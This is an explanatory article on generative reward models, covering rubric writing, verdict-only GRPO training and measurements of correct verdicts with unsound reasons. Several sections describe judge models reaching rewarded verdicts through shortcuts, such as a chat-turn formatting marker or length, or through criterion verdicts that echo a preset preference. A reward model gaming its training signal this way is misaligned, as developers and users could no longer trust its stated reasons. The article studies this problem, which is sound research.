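# Supervision of intermediate rubrics in generative reward models

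## What does a generative reward model write before it gives a verdict?

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation of one or more responses to a prompt and then gives a verdict, which is a score or a preference. Developers use that verdict to train another language model. The evaluation is often a rubric, a list of criteria that the model usually writes for the case at hand, with a judgment under each. Most training methods reward the model only for a verdict that agrees with a human label. Supervising the intermediate rubric adds a reward for the rubric itself, so that the model also learns to choose sensible criteria and apply them correctly.

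Developers use reward models because much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked automatically. A script can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run a program against its tests, but it cannot measure whether a short story is engaging. For such tasks, developers have people compare outputs, train a reward model to reproduce their judgments, and use it to grade far more outputs than people could read. The language model trained on these grades, called the policy, learns to produce outputs that receive higher grades.

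Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label that records which response people preferred. A scalar reward model gives each response a single score $R$. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B is $\sigma(R_A - R_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A scores two points higher than B, this probability is about 88%. Training raises the probability that the preferred response wins. The model doesn't explain its scores. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of 0.6543 out of 1, which might stand for helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some blend of them.

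A generative reward model keeps a language model's ordinary text output. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the judgment as a string of tokens that the model generates one after another, given the prompt and both responses. The verdict, which is the final preference or score, is a few tokens within that string, and a script extracts it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semi-scalar" for hybrid models that write a critique and also produce a scalar value.

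### Datasets and benchmarks

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference part of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of human feedback and preferences on model responses. Three to five people judged each of some 40,000 pairs of responses. Each annotator chose a step on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most closely, but discarded the pair if even those three were too far apart. Training a reward model only on the resulting one-letter label leaves out the justifications.

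The standard tests of reward models consist of similar pairs of responses. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt, across chat, reasoning and safety. Wang and colleagues consider it no longer a useful test because the best models score above 95% and because layout alone reveals the winner in some math items, where the correct response puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it after a heading. *RM-Bench* (2024) takes both responses from the same strong model and adds variants of each with controlled style, so polish is a poor guide to which response is labeled better. JudgeBench tests language models as judges.

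Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure the trained policy. A language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the benchmark reports how often the policy wins. AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, a sensible precaution because language-model judges tend to score longer answers higher. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists this bias among several.

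### The parts of a written evaluation

An evaluation has up to four parts: hidden reasoning, a rubric, criterion verdicts and the final verdict. A criterion verdict is the judgment on a single criterion that response A is better, response B is better, or the two tie. Published systems differ in which of these parts they include and in what order.

RM-R1 first classifies the task. If the task involves mathematics, code or multi-step inference, the model solves the problem itself and judges the two responses against its own solution, so correctness largely takes the place of a rubric. If the task involves conversation, style or safety, the model writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies its choices, compares the responses using quotations or summaries from each, and names a winner. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, for which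 RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It preferred the response with explanations, partly because the other response listed symptoms, including vision loss, that it considered atypical of the disease. A comparison model without the same preparatory training chose the other response, praising its relevance and tidy list. RM-R1's objection to vision loss is questionable, however, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication.

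STEP-GRM, the reward model that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, has a stricter format. It tags each criterion as either a "Hard Rule", for something objectively checkable such as length or required content, or a "Principle", for a quality such as clarity. The criterion must not mention either response. Directly after each criterion, the model writes a criterion verdict, which it should reach on that criterion alone. After the whole list, it writes A or B as its overall verdict. The model therefore gives its verdict on the first criterion before it writes the second, whereas RM-R1 writes the entire rubric before it compares the responses.

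Many current language models produce reasoning that the user normally does not see before they give an answer. A reward model built on one of them can do the same, so it may have already compared the responses before it writes the rubric. Chen and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in STEP-GRM, so that model writes only the visible evaluation.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented. A user asks for an email of at most 80 words that declines an invitation and gives a reason. Response A has 70 words and is curt. Response B has 130 words and is warm, but it hedges, so that the host might still hope for a yes. Both give a reason. People prefer A. Here are two evaluations with the same four criteria:

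| Criterion | Sound evaluation | Echoing evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email should have at most 80 words | A: 70 words against 130 | A: 70 words against 130 |
| The email should give a reason | Tie: both do | A: its reason is more convincing |
| The email should be warm | B: A is curt | A: its brevity is considerate |
| The email should refuse clearly | A: B leaves the matter open | A: B leaves the matter open |
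| **Verdict** | **A** | **A** |

The right column shows what Chen and colleagues call echoing, in which the verdict on each criterion repeats the final preference regardless of what the criterion is. One response may be better on every criterion, so matching verdicts are not suspicious in themselves. But checking these four verdicts against the emails shows that two of them have no support.

### Choosing criteria, comparing, combining

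Chen and colleagues divide an evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the responses compare on each, and how to combine these comparisons into a preference. A model can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

Suppose the rubric for the email had asked for warmth, a personal touch and a friendly closing but left out the word limit. B would still win even if every comparison were accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a rubric with a missing requirement can mislead even when the feedback that follows is fluent. In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues tested models on the hard chat items of RewardBench with no criteria, with the model's own criteria, and with criteria written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those whose resulting scores agreed with the label. Gemma-2-27B, an open model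 from Google, scored 59.1% with no criteria, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% under the same three conditions. The filtered criteria improved both models' scores, but self-written criteria improved only Gemma's. Because the filter used the labels, some of the gain may come from criteria that hint at the right answer.

Comparing responses under one criterion is a narrower task. A model can count words to check whether an email has more than 80, and read the email to judge whether it is warm. Neither answer depends on which email is better overall.

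The weights determine how much each criterion verdict counts toward the final verdict. In the sound evaluation, A wins two criteria, B wins one, and one is a tie. With equal weights, A wins. If warmth counts three times as much as each of the others, B wins by three to two on the same criterion verdicts. If a response must meet the word limit to be considered at all, A wins whatever the weights. STEP-GRM's instructions treat hard rules as this kind of requirement and use principles to break ties.

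Developers can fix the combination by formula or leave it to the model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both. In their explicit version a judge decides for each criterion $j$ whether a response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. Policies trained on the implicit ratings did better on a set of medical questions (0.319 against 0.298 with rubrics by GPT-4o, and 0.311 against 0.256 with rubrics by the smaller o3-mini). However, nobody can check how the judge added up the criteria. The same is true of RM-R1 and STEP-GRM, where the model writes the final verdict after the criterion verdicts and no formula computes it from them.

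### Pairwise and pointwise judging

A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks one, as in the email table. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, and the verdict comes from comparing the scores. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For the emails, the word limit and the reason might be essential, the clear refusal important and the warmth optional. Email A meets every criterion except warmth and scores 2.7 out of 3, or 0.90. Email B meets only the criteria for reason and warmth and scores 1.3 out of 3, or 0.43.

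The word "pointwise" covers two arrangements. Anugraha and colleagues' judge sees a single response and rates it from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues' model sees all the responses together and scores each from 1 to 10, so its criteria can still reflect the differences between them. Pointwise scoring has the advantage of working for any number of responses. Pairwise judging can favour a response because of its position, and the usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Chen and colleagues report the average accuracy over the two orders.

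### Who writes the rubric, and when

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric reward models that has not been peer reviewed, divides the process into a generator that produces criteria, a judge that applies them, and a function that aggregates the results. In RM-R1, STEP-GRM and the system of Liu and colleagues, one model does all of this in a single pass. Gunjal and colleagues use GPT-4o or o3-mini to write the rubrics and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to apply them. The R3 models of Anugraha and colleagues take as input a rubric that a person or another model may have written. Separating the rubric writer from the judge makes it easier to locate a fault, because researchers can give the same rubric to a different judge. When one model writes both the criteria and the verdict, they come from the same computation and may share a cause, such as a bias toward long answers.

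The timing of the criteria matters for a related reason. Gunjal and colleagues write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from the question and a reference answer, before the policy has produced any responses. These criteria cannot favour a particular response, but several may cover points on which the two responses turn out to be equally good. RM-R1, STEP-GRM and Liu's model write their criteria after seeing the responses, so they can focus on the differences. However, a model that already favours email B can also leave out the criterion about the word limit.

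### How GRPO trains a reward model

The reinforcement-learning method behind most of these systems is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Developers use it to train policies on rewards from a reward model. They also use it to train the reward model itself, and then the "output" to be reinforced is a written evaluation. It works as follows:

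1. The model writes several evaluations of the same preference pair, for instance eight. They differ because the model samples its words at random from its own probabilities.
2. A rule gives each evaluation a reward. In verdict-only training the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage: subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
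4. The update makes the tokens of evaluations with a positive advantage more probable and those of evaluations with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose that six of eight evaluations of the two emails end in A, the correct verdict, and two in B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct evaluation has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. This is why Chen and colleagues train STEP-GRM only on pairs that the starting model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. RM-R1 uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because the standardisation in step 3 removes any change of scale.

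GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by doing without this network. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate instead. To limit how much the model changes, GRPO uses a clip that removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update. An optional KL penalty also grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Liu and colleagues rely on a strong KL penalty to keep the format of the evaluations intact, while STEP-GRM has no KL penalty and rewards correct format directly.

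*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage when rewards are 0 or 1. Every token of an output has the same advantage, whether it is in the first criterion or the verdict. The sound evaluation of the emails and the echoing one both end in A, so verdict-only training gives them the same reward.

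## What does training on the final verdict alone reward?

Verdict-only training has a short objective. Given a prompt $x$ with two responses and a label $l$, the model writes a rationale $z$, meaning its stated reasons in whatever form, and then a verdict $v$. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula does not mention $z$. The rationale still affects the reward, because the model generates the verdict after it and with it in view. Averaged over the verdicts that could follow, a rationale earns

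$$E[R \mid x, z] = P(v = l \mid x, z),$$

the probability that this model, having written these reasons, goes on to name the right response. Training therefore favours whatever text leads this model to correct verdicts. Often that will be a good argument, but a false reason that leads to the right response earns as much as a true one. If the model had in effect settled on A before it wrote anything, the probability hardly varies with $z$, and the reward carries almost no information about the reasons.

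*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main problem in training reasoning models as one final reward supervising many tokens. Suppose that four of the six email evaluations that ended in A were sound and two were echoing. GRPO then applies the same advantage to the unsupported remark that A's "reason is more convincing" as to the accurate word count, making both more probable. It can also make correct statements less probable. Suppose that one of the two losing evaluations made all four comparisons correctly but gave warmth triple weight and so ended in B. Its advantage of −1.73 applies to every token, including the correct statement that A has 70 words and B has 130.

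### Four reward models trained on verdicts

Published systems change this objective only slightly. Three of the best known are RM-R1, which uses a procedure called Chain-of-Rubrics; DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues trained with Self-Principled Critique Tuning; and J1, from Meta.

| | RM-R1 | DeepSeek-GRM | J1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1 for the correct verdict, otherwise −1 | 1 if the best response has the highest score, otherwise −1 | 1 for the correct verdict, otherwise 0 |
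| Format term | None | None, but a larger KL penalty | None |
| Term for position consistency | None | None | In one variant, both orders must be right |
| Training before GRPO | Imitation of about 8,700 evaluations by stronger models | Imitation of sampled evaluations with correct scores | None |

RM-R1's reward does not depend on its rubric or weights, so an evaluation with a careless rubric still receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict is correct. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct format, but it made no significant difference. They attributed this to the model having already learned the format during the imitation stage.

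When DeepSeek-GRM compares two or more responses, its reward depends only on which one it scores highest, so scores of 6 and 5 get the same reward as 10 and 1. The order of the other responses doesn't matter. When there is only one response, its score has to equal the true score to be rewarded.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model produced the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reached a wrong answer. The researchers labelled each pair according to how they had built it, so no person had to compare the responses.

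J1's training batches contain each pair of responses in both orders. In the stricter variant, the model earns a reward of 1 only if it judges the pair correctly in both. On a benchmark of responses to questions with checkable answers, this raised the share of pairs that the 8B model judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. The share of verdicts that flipped with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The consistency term reduces order-dependent verdicts, but it still checks only the verdicts, so a model that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

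Whitehouse and colleagues also report that adding a format reward, or giving a reward of −1 for wrong verdicts, slightly lowered performance. The effect of the −1 reward is odd, because GRPO's standardisation normally cancels such a change of scale. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval (205 pairs) but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. These differences are probably chance variation between training runs, and gains of two or three points on the smaller benchmarks may also be.

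*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a fourth system, RRM, which also learns to reason before it gives a reward. Its training used reinforcement learning without explicit reasoning traces, so RRM had no teacher's rationale to imitate.

### Fine-tuning on evaluations with correct verdicts

Developers can also train on verdicts alone without reinforcement learning, by having a strong model write evaluations, keeping those with the correct verdict, and fine-tuning a smaller model to reproduce them. Anugraha and colleagues did this for R3. DeepSeek-R1 evaluated 20,000 examples, and they kept the roughly 14,000 whose score matched the label. They then selected for difficulty by removing examples that a small model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000. Human evaluators assessed the factual correctness and coherence of the reasoning, but neither filter used their assessments.

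Unlike this procedure, GRPO penalises a rationale that leads to the right verdict only half the time whenever it leads to the wrong one. Filtering removes those failures from the training set but keeps the evaluations that reached the right verdict by luck. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in the remaining evaluations, without ever penalising the rationale.

DeepSeek-GRM's imitation stage uses evaluations sampled from pretrained models. In some cases these models rarely produce correct scores, so Liu and colleagues add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint for some of the samples. A model given the answer doesn't have to work it out, and they observed that the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The unhinted samples were also more useful. Removing them lowered the model's average score after this stage from 68.8 to 67.4, while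 removing the hinted samples lowered it to 68.0.

Part of RM-R1's training data is similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first set of evaluations, and about a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on the harder chat tasks. Chen and colleagues gave the wrong ones to OpenAI's o3 with the correct answers, and o3 wrote corrected versions. The new reasons may well be good, but a correct verdict is no longer evidence of that, because o3 had the answer when it wrote them.

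### Why a two-way choice is a weak check

Verdict-only training uses the same kind of reward as training on mathematics, where a model is rewarded for a correct final answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this reward is much less useful for comparing two responses. A mathematics problem usually has so many possible answers that faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right one, but a comparison has only two, so faulty reasoning can often reach the right one. They note that people who train models on mathematics often discard multiple-choice and true-or-false problems for this reason, or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions, which cannot be done with pairwise comparisons.

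A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let a share $s$ of a model's evaluations be sound and always correct, and let the rest guess evenly among $k$ possible answers. The share of correct verdicts is $s + (1-s)/k$, and the share of these that come with unsound reasons is

$$U = \frac{(1-s)/k}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

With $s = 0.6$, the results are:

| Task | Correct verdicts | Unsound share of correct verdicts |
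| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two responses | 80% | 25% |
| Choose correctly in both orders, with separate guesses | 70% | 14% |
| Give a score from 1 to 5 | 68% | 12% |
| Give one of 1,000 possible answers | 60.04% | 0.07% |

The 60% figure is illustrative, and the other assumptions favor verdict-only training. Sound evaluations don't always match the label, because labels contain errors and reasonable people disagree. If they match it 85% of the time, the unsound share of rewarded evaluations in the two-way case rises from 25% to 28%. Unsound evaluations also tend to do better than chance, since length and polish often accompany quality. If they are right 70% of the time and sound evaluations are always right, the unsound share is 32%. The contrast with mathematics is also somewhat overstated, because wrong methods don't spread their answers evenly over a thousand numbers, and some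 errors cancel.

Training on the verdict alone makes guessing less common over many pairs, even though a quarter of the rewarded evaluations are unsound. In a large GRPO group with 80% correct verdicts, an evaluation with a correct verdict has an advantage of +0.5 and one with a wrong verdict has −2.0. Sound evaluations always receive +0.5, while guesses receive +0.5 half the time and −2.0 the other half, which averages −0.75. Wang and colleagues are right that lucky guesses add noise to the reward, but this noise slows learning and does not by itself push the model toward bad reasons.

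Shortcuts are a more serious problem because they can produce the correct verdict on nearly all the training data. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in a widely used collection of preference pairs. In one part, about 30% of the pairs, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and the preferred responses did not. A judge could have reached the correct verdict on every pair in that part by checking for the marker. Its average advantage would have been no lower than a careful judge's, whatever its rubric said. The researchers removed those pairs, but subtler patterns are harder to find, and a verdict-only reward does not reveal them as long as the verdicts are correct.

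### The case for verdict-only training

The most practical argument for training on the verdict alone is that labels are plentiful. RM-R1's training set has about 72,000 pairs from seven sources, and Liu and colleagues note that any preference dataset can supply their reward. J1's method needs no human labels. Written human reasons are scarcer. HelpSteer3 has them, but Wang and colleagues observe that most datasets contain only labels.

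Verdict accuracy also rises, sometimes by a lot. J1's training raised the 8B Llama model's accuracy from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench and from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench, far more than the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues measured how much each step added to the RewardBench score of the 32B version of RM-R1. The untrained model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning with rewards for verdict and format alone raised this to 89.5%. Asking for rubrics in the prompt added 0.6 points, sorting the tasks into chat and reasoning added 0.7, and the imitation stage added another 0.6. The reward for verdicts and format therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

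The written reasons seem to contribute to this accuracy even though training doesn't reward them directly. DeepSeek-GRM's average score over several benchmarks drops from 69.9 to 67.5 when it doesn't write its own criteria. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to give the verdict without reasoning, and it averaged 77.4% over three benchmarks, against 81.2% for RM-R1. Reinforcement learning may explain part of that gap, but a model trained only on the roughly 8,700 imitation examples also did better with reasoning (79.2%) than without (76.6%).

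Another advantage is that the model can find its own way of judging. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that J1 learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer, compare the responses with it, and recheck whether they were correct, although the reward specified none of these steps. Comparing the model's reasons with a reference rationale, written by a person or a strong model, could limit this freedom. One reader might prefer email A because it respects the word limit and another because it refuses clearly. Both are good reasons, but a model trained to match the first reader's reason would lose reward for giving the second's.

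A process reward, which separately rewards the quality of the rationale, needs a way to measure that quality, and the measurement can be wrong. Suppose the earlier example, with 60% sound evaluations, also has a checker that misjudges one rationale in five. If the model earns 1 only when the verdict is correct and the checker approves the rationale, the unsound share of rewarded evaluations falls from 25% to about 8%. However, 12% of all evaluations are now sound and correct but unrewarded. Random errors of this size may be acceptable. Systematic errors are worse, because if the checker approves long critiques more often, the model will learn to write long critiques. A verdict label avoids this problem because it stays the same however the critique is worded.

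Unsound reasons may not matter in themselves, since the policy usually receives only the score or preference, not the rationale. If a reward model's verdicts were correct on every response the policy could produce, bad reasons would do the policy no harm. On this view, reasons matter because they help predict how the reward model will behave on responses unlike those in its training data. *Reward Reasoning Model* offers some encouraging evidence about verdicts on new questions. It used RRM as the only source of reward on questions without known answers, and the policy improved significantly on GPQA, a reasoning benchmark.

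Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for rewarding verdicts, although they compare this with imitation rather than with a process reward. They consider a robust feature, such as real quality, that always determines the label, and a trivial feature, such as length, that usually agrees with it. Imitation data come from successful evaluations, where the two features seldom disagree, while reinforcement learning uses the full range of cases, where they disagree more often. Suppose that length favours the wrong response in 1% of the imitation data and 10% of the full range. Switching from length to quality then reduces the imitation error by only one percentage point but raises the expected reward by ten percentage points. Only a judge that follows quality earns the maximum reward, so reinforcement learning gives the judge a stronger incentive to stop relying on length.

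The argument holds under its assumptions, and it explains why varied and difficult pairs improve verdict-only training. It requires some training pairs on which the shortcut fails. The pairs with the chat marker included no such cases, so a model that judged by the marker would also have earned the maximum reward. The proof also treats a judge as a function from a pair of responses to a verdict, with no rationale. A model that judges by quality but writes false reasons is therefore as optimal as one that writes the true ones.

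In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with PPO on a verdict-only reward and compared the models' reasons with reference rationales before and after training. The 14B model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts whose reasons failed the comparison also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share rose by about nine points on each of two other benchmarks. It changed little for the 8B model, falling by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rising by one to two points on the others. The reasons did not clearly improve along with the verdicts in either model, though two models are a small sample.

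## How often does a correct verdict come with unsound reasons?

Published estimates range from about 6% to 59% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and on how researchers check its reasons. Most come from HelpSteer3 because its annotators explained their preferences, which lets researchers compare a model's reasons with theirs. A rationale therefore counts as unsound here if it doesn't match a reference rationale, so a true and relevant reason can fail if the reference leaves it out.

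### Comparing critiques with the annotators' own

Wang and colleagues, who call their training method RM-NLHF, tested their claim that a model can choose correctly between two options despite faulty reasoning. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models under test, compare each model's critiques with the annotators' on the HelpSteer3 validation set.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts | Share of flawed critiques that reached the right verdict (calculated) |
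| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.24% | 45% |

The paper's own summary puts the flawed share at 20–30%, which is too low for two of these three models.

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which the researchers found was almost always true. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% of all evaluations were right with a flawed critique and 17.9% were wrong, so a flawed critique reached the right verdict about 54% of the time. All three values in the last column are close to the 50% expected if verdicts with flawed critiques were random. However, a critique that argues for the wrong response can hardly match the annotators' reasons for preferring the right one, so the measure itself partly produces the link between wrong verdicts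 and flawed critiques.

For comparison, the researchers also tested models on math problems from MATH-500, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the solutions against reference solutions. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model, which fits their argument about the number of possible answers. But the contrast may come partly from how the reasoning was checked. A mathematical derivation can be valid even if it differs from the reference, while a critique has to resemble what the annotators wrote.

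A flawed critique is either false or true but trivial. In one of the paper's examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but it does so because of the structure and calls both responses factually correct. The human critic prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies, which the reward model missed.

To choose a measure of similarity, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested which automatic method agreed best with their labels. The method they adopted extracts the core points from both critiques, leaves out minor complaints, and computes an F1 score:

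$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique, and $r$ is the share of the human points that the model found. With Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing the critiques, this method agreed with the hand labels in 45 of the 49 cases. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the model's critiques without seeing the human ones, it agreed in only 36.

The checker was right in 45 of only 49 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 81% to 97%. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, a measured rate of 26% flawed critiques corresponds to a true rate of about 21% at 92% accuracy and about 11% at 81% accuracy. Checker errors are therefore unlikely to account for all the flawed critiques, but the exact share of flawed critiques is uncertain.

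### Counting how many human reasons a model finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer comparison, which they call MetaJudge. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair of responses into separate, concrete points. It drops vague remarks and repetitions.
2. The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Every model writes a list of the same length, for instance five reasons.
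3. An evaluator model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the list covers each human point. Its instructions tell it to prefer low scores and to give nothing for a vague complaint.
4. Each of the model's reasons can count for only one human point, so a single broad criticism cannot match several.

Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the model recovers. If $H_k$ is the set of human points for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching, then over $N$ pairs

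$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}.$$

For example, a model that fully matches one of four human points, half-matches another and misses the other two scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, on that pair.

The test set has 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, 250 each from code, general, multilingual and science questions. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points extracted from the human annotators' comments, with an average of 4.37 per pair. They inspected 93 pairs by hand and found that the points faithfully reflected the comments.

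Among the 19 models tested, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. Models with similar verdict accuracy could differ widely in consistency. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy, but Flash's consistency was much lower.

In one case, o3 and o3-mini both reached the annotators' verdict, but only o3 gave any of their reasons. A user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with the phrase "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. They preferred response B, noting that response A left out the product name, used hashtags, and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 found three of these four points, including the name and the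 limit. o3-mini found none. It praised B's emojis, clear labels, and a heading saying the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

A score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of correct verdicts have unsound reasons. The average includes pairs on which the verdict was wrong. A judge that correctly names only one decisive flaw scores 0.25 if the annotators made four points. The human list also combines several people's comments, so even a careful annotator working alone would miss some of them. Interpreting 0.4 would require knowing how many of the points an annotator finds when someone else writes the list.

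Two design choices also affect the score. GPT-5 is instructed to keep only points about problems, so a model that explains its verdict by the strengths of the better response has few points that can match the human ones. And because the measure counts only the human points that a model recovers, false reasons can lower the score only by taking up places on the model's list. Rationale consistency is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a verdict is right for the wrong reasons.

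The paper calls a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model with other aims behaves well during training to avoid correction. Wang and colleagues do not claim that reward models deceive their trainers in this way.

### Checking for the decisive reason

Lai and colleagues directly measure how often correct verdicts come with unsound reasons, using a meta-judge, a model that judges another judge's rationale. The meta-judge identifies the decisive reasons in the reference rationale, such as a factual error in the losing response, and passes the reward model's rationale only if it names them. A rationale fails if it cites tone when the reference cites a calculation error, or if it only says vaguely that one response is more detailed.

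Spurious correctness, $S$, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails:

$$S = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with a failed rationale}}{\text{correct verdicts}}$$

The fidelity score, $F$, is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right, so $F = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - S)$. The table gives results for nine of the models. The first three columns are for HelpSteer3, and the last is for PPE-Preference, which has preference labels but no written reasons.

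| Model | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Spurious correctness on PPE-Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 26.2% |
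| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, the nine models are within seven points of each other in accuracy, but their fidelity scores range from 30.6% to 73.7%. RRM-32B is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, yet far more of its correct verdicts come with failed rationales.

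Lai and colleagues observe that models have lower rates when they reason at length before answering. This holds for GPT-5 (11.7% with reasoning, 20.5% without), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 has the higher rate on all three benchmarks (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3).

The specialised reward models do poorly, although their developers trained them to judge. This evidence alone does not show that verdict-only training is the cause. Qwen3-14B, a general model, also has a rate of 40%. The two versions of RM-R1 are almost 18 points apart, although they have the same size and training recipe and differ only in the model they start from. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after training.

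### Does verdict-only training make the reasons worse?

Three papers make this comparison. In the table, "before" means the model at the start of reinforcement learning and "after" means the same model after training on verdicts alone.

| Source and measure | Better if | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | higher | 0.2505 | 0.2108 |
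| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, creative writing | higher | 0.2385 | 0.1677 |
| Chen and colleagues: match between criteria and human references | higher | 30.18% | 27.43% |
| Chen and colleagues: accuracy of criterion verdicts | higher | 58.62% | 54.28% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | lower | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| The same, RewardBench 2 | lower | 20.1% | 29.0% |
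| The same, PPE-Preference | lower | 36.9% | 45.7% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | lower | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| The same, RewardBench 2 | lower | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| The same, PPE-Preference | lower | 45.2% | 47.4% |

Nine of the ten measurements got worse, including five of the six from Lai and colleagues. The ten measurements come from only four trained models, all from the Qwen3 family, so they are not ten independent results. The deterioration is not specific to one training algorithm, since it occurred both with PPO, which Lai and colleagues used, and with GRPO, which the other two groups used.

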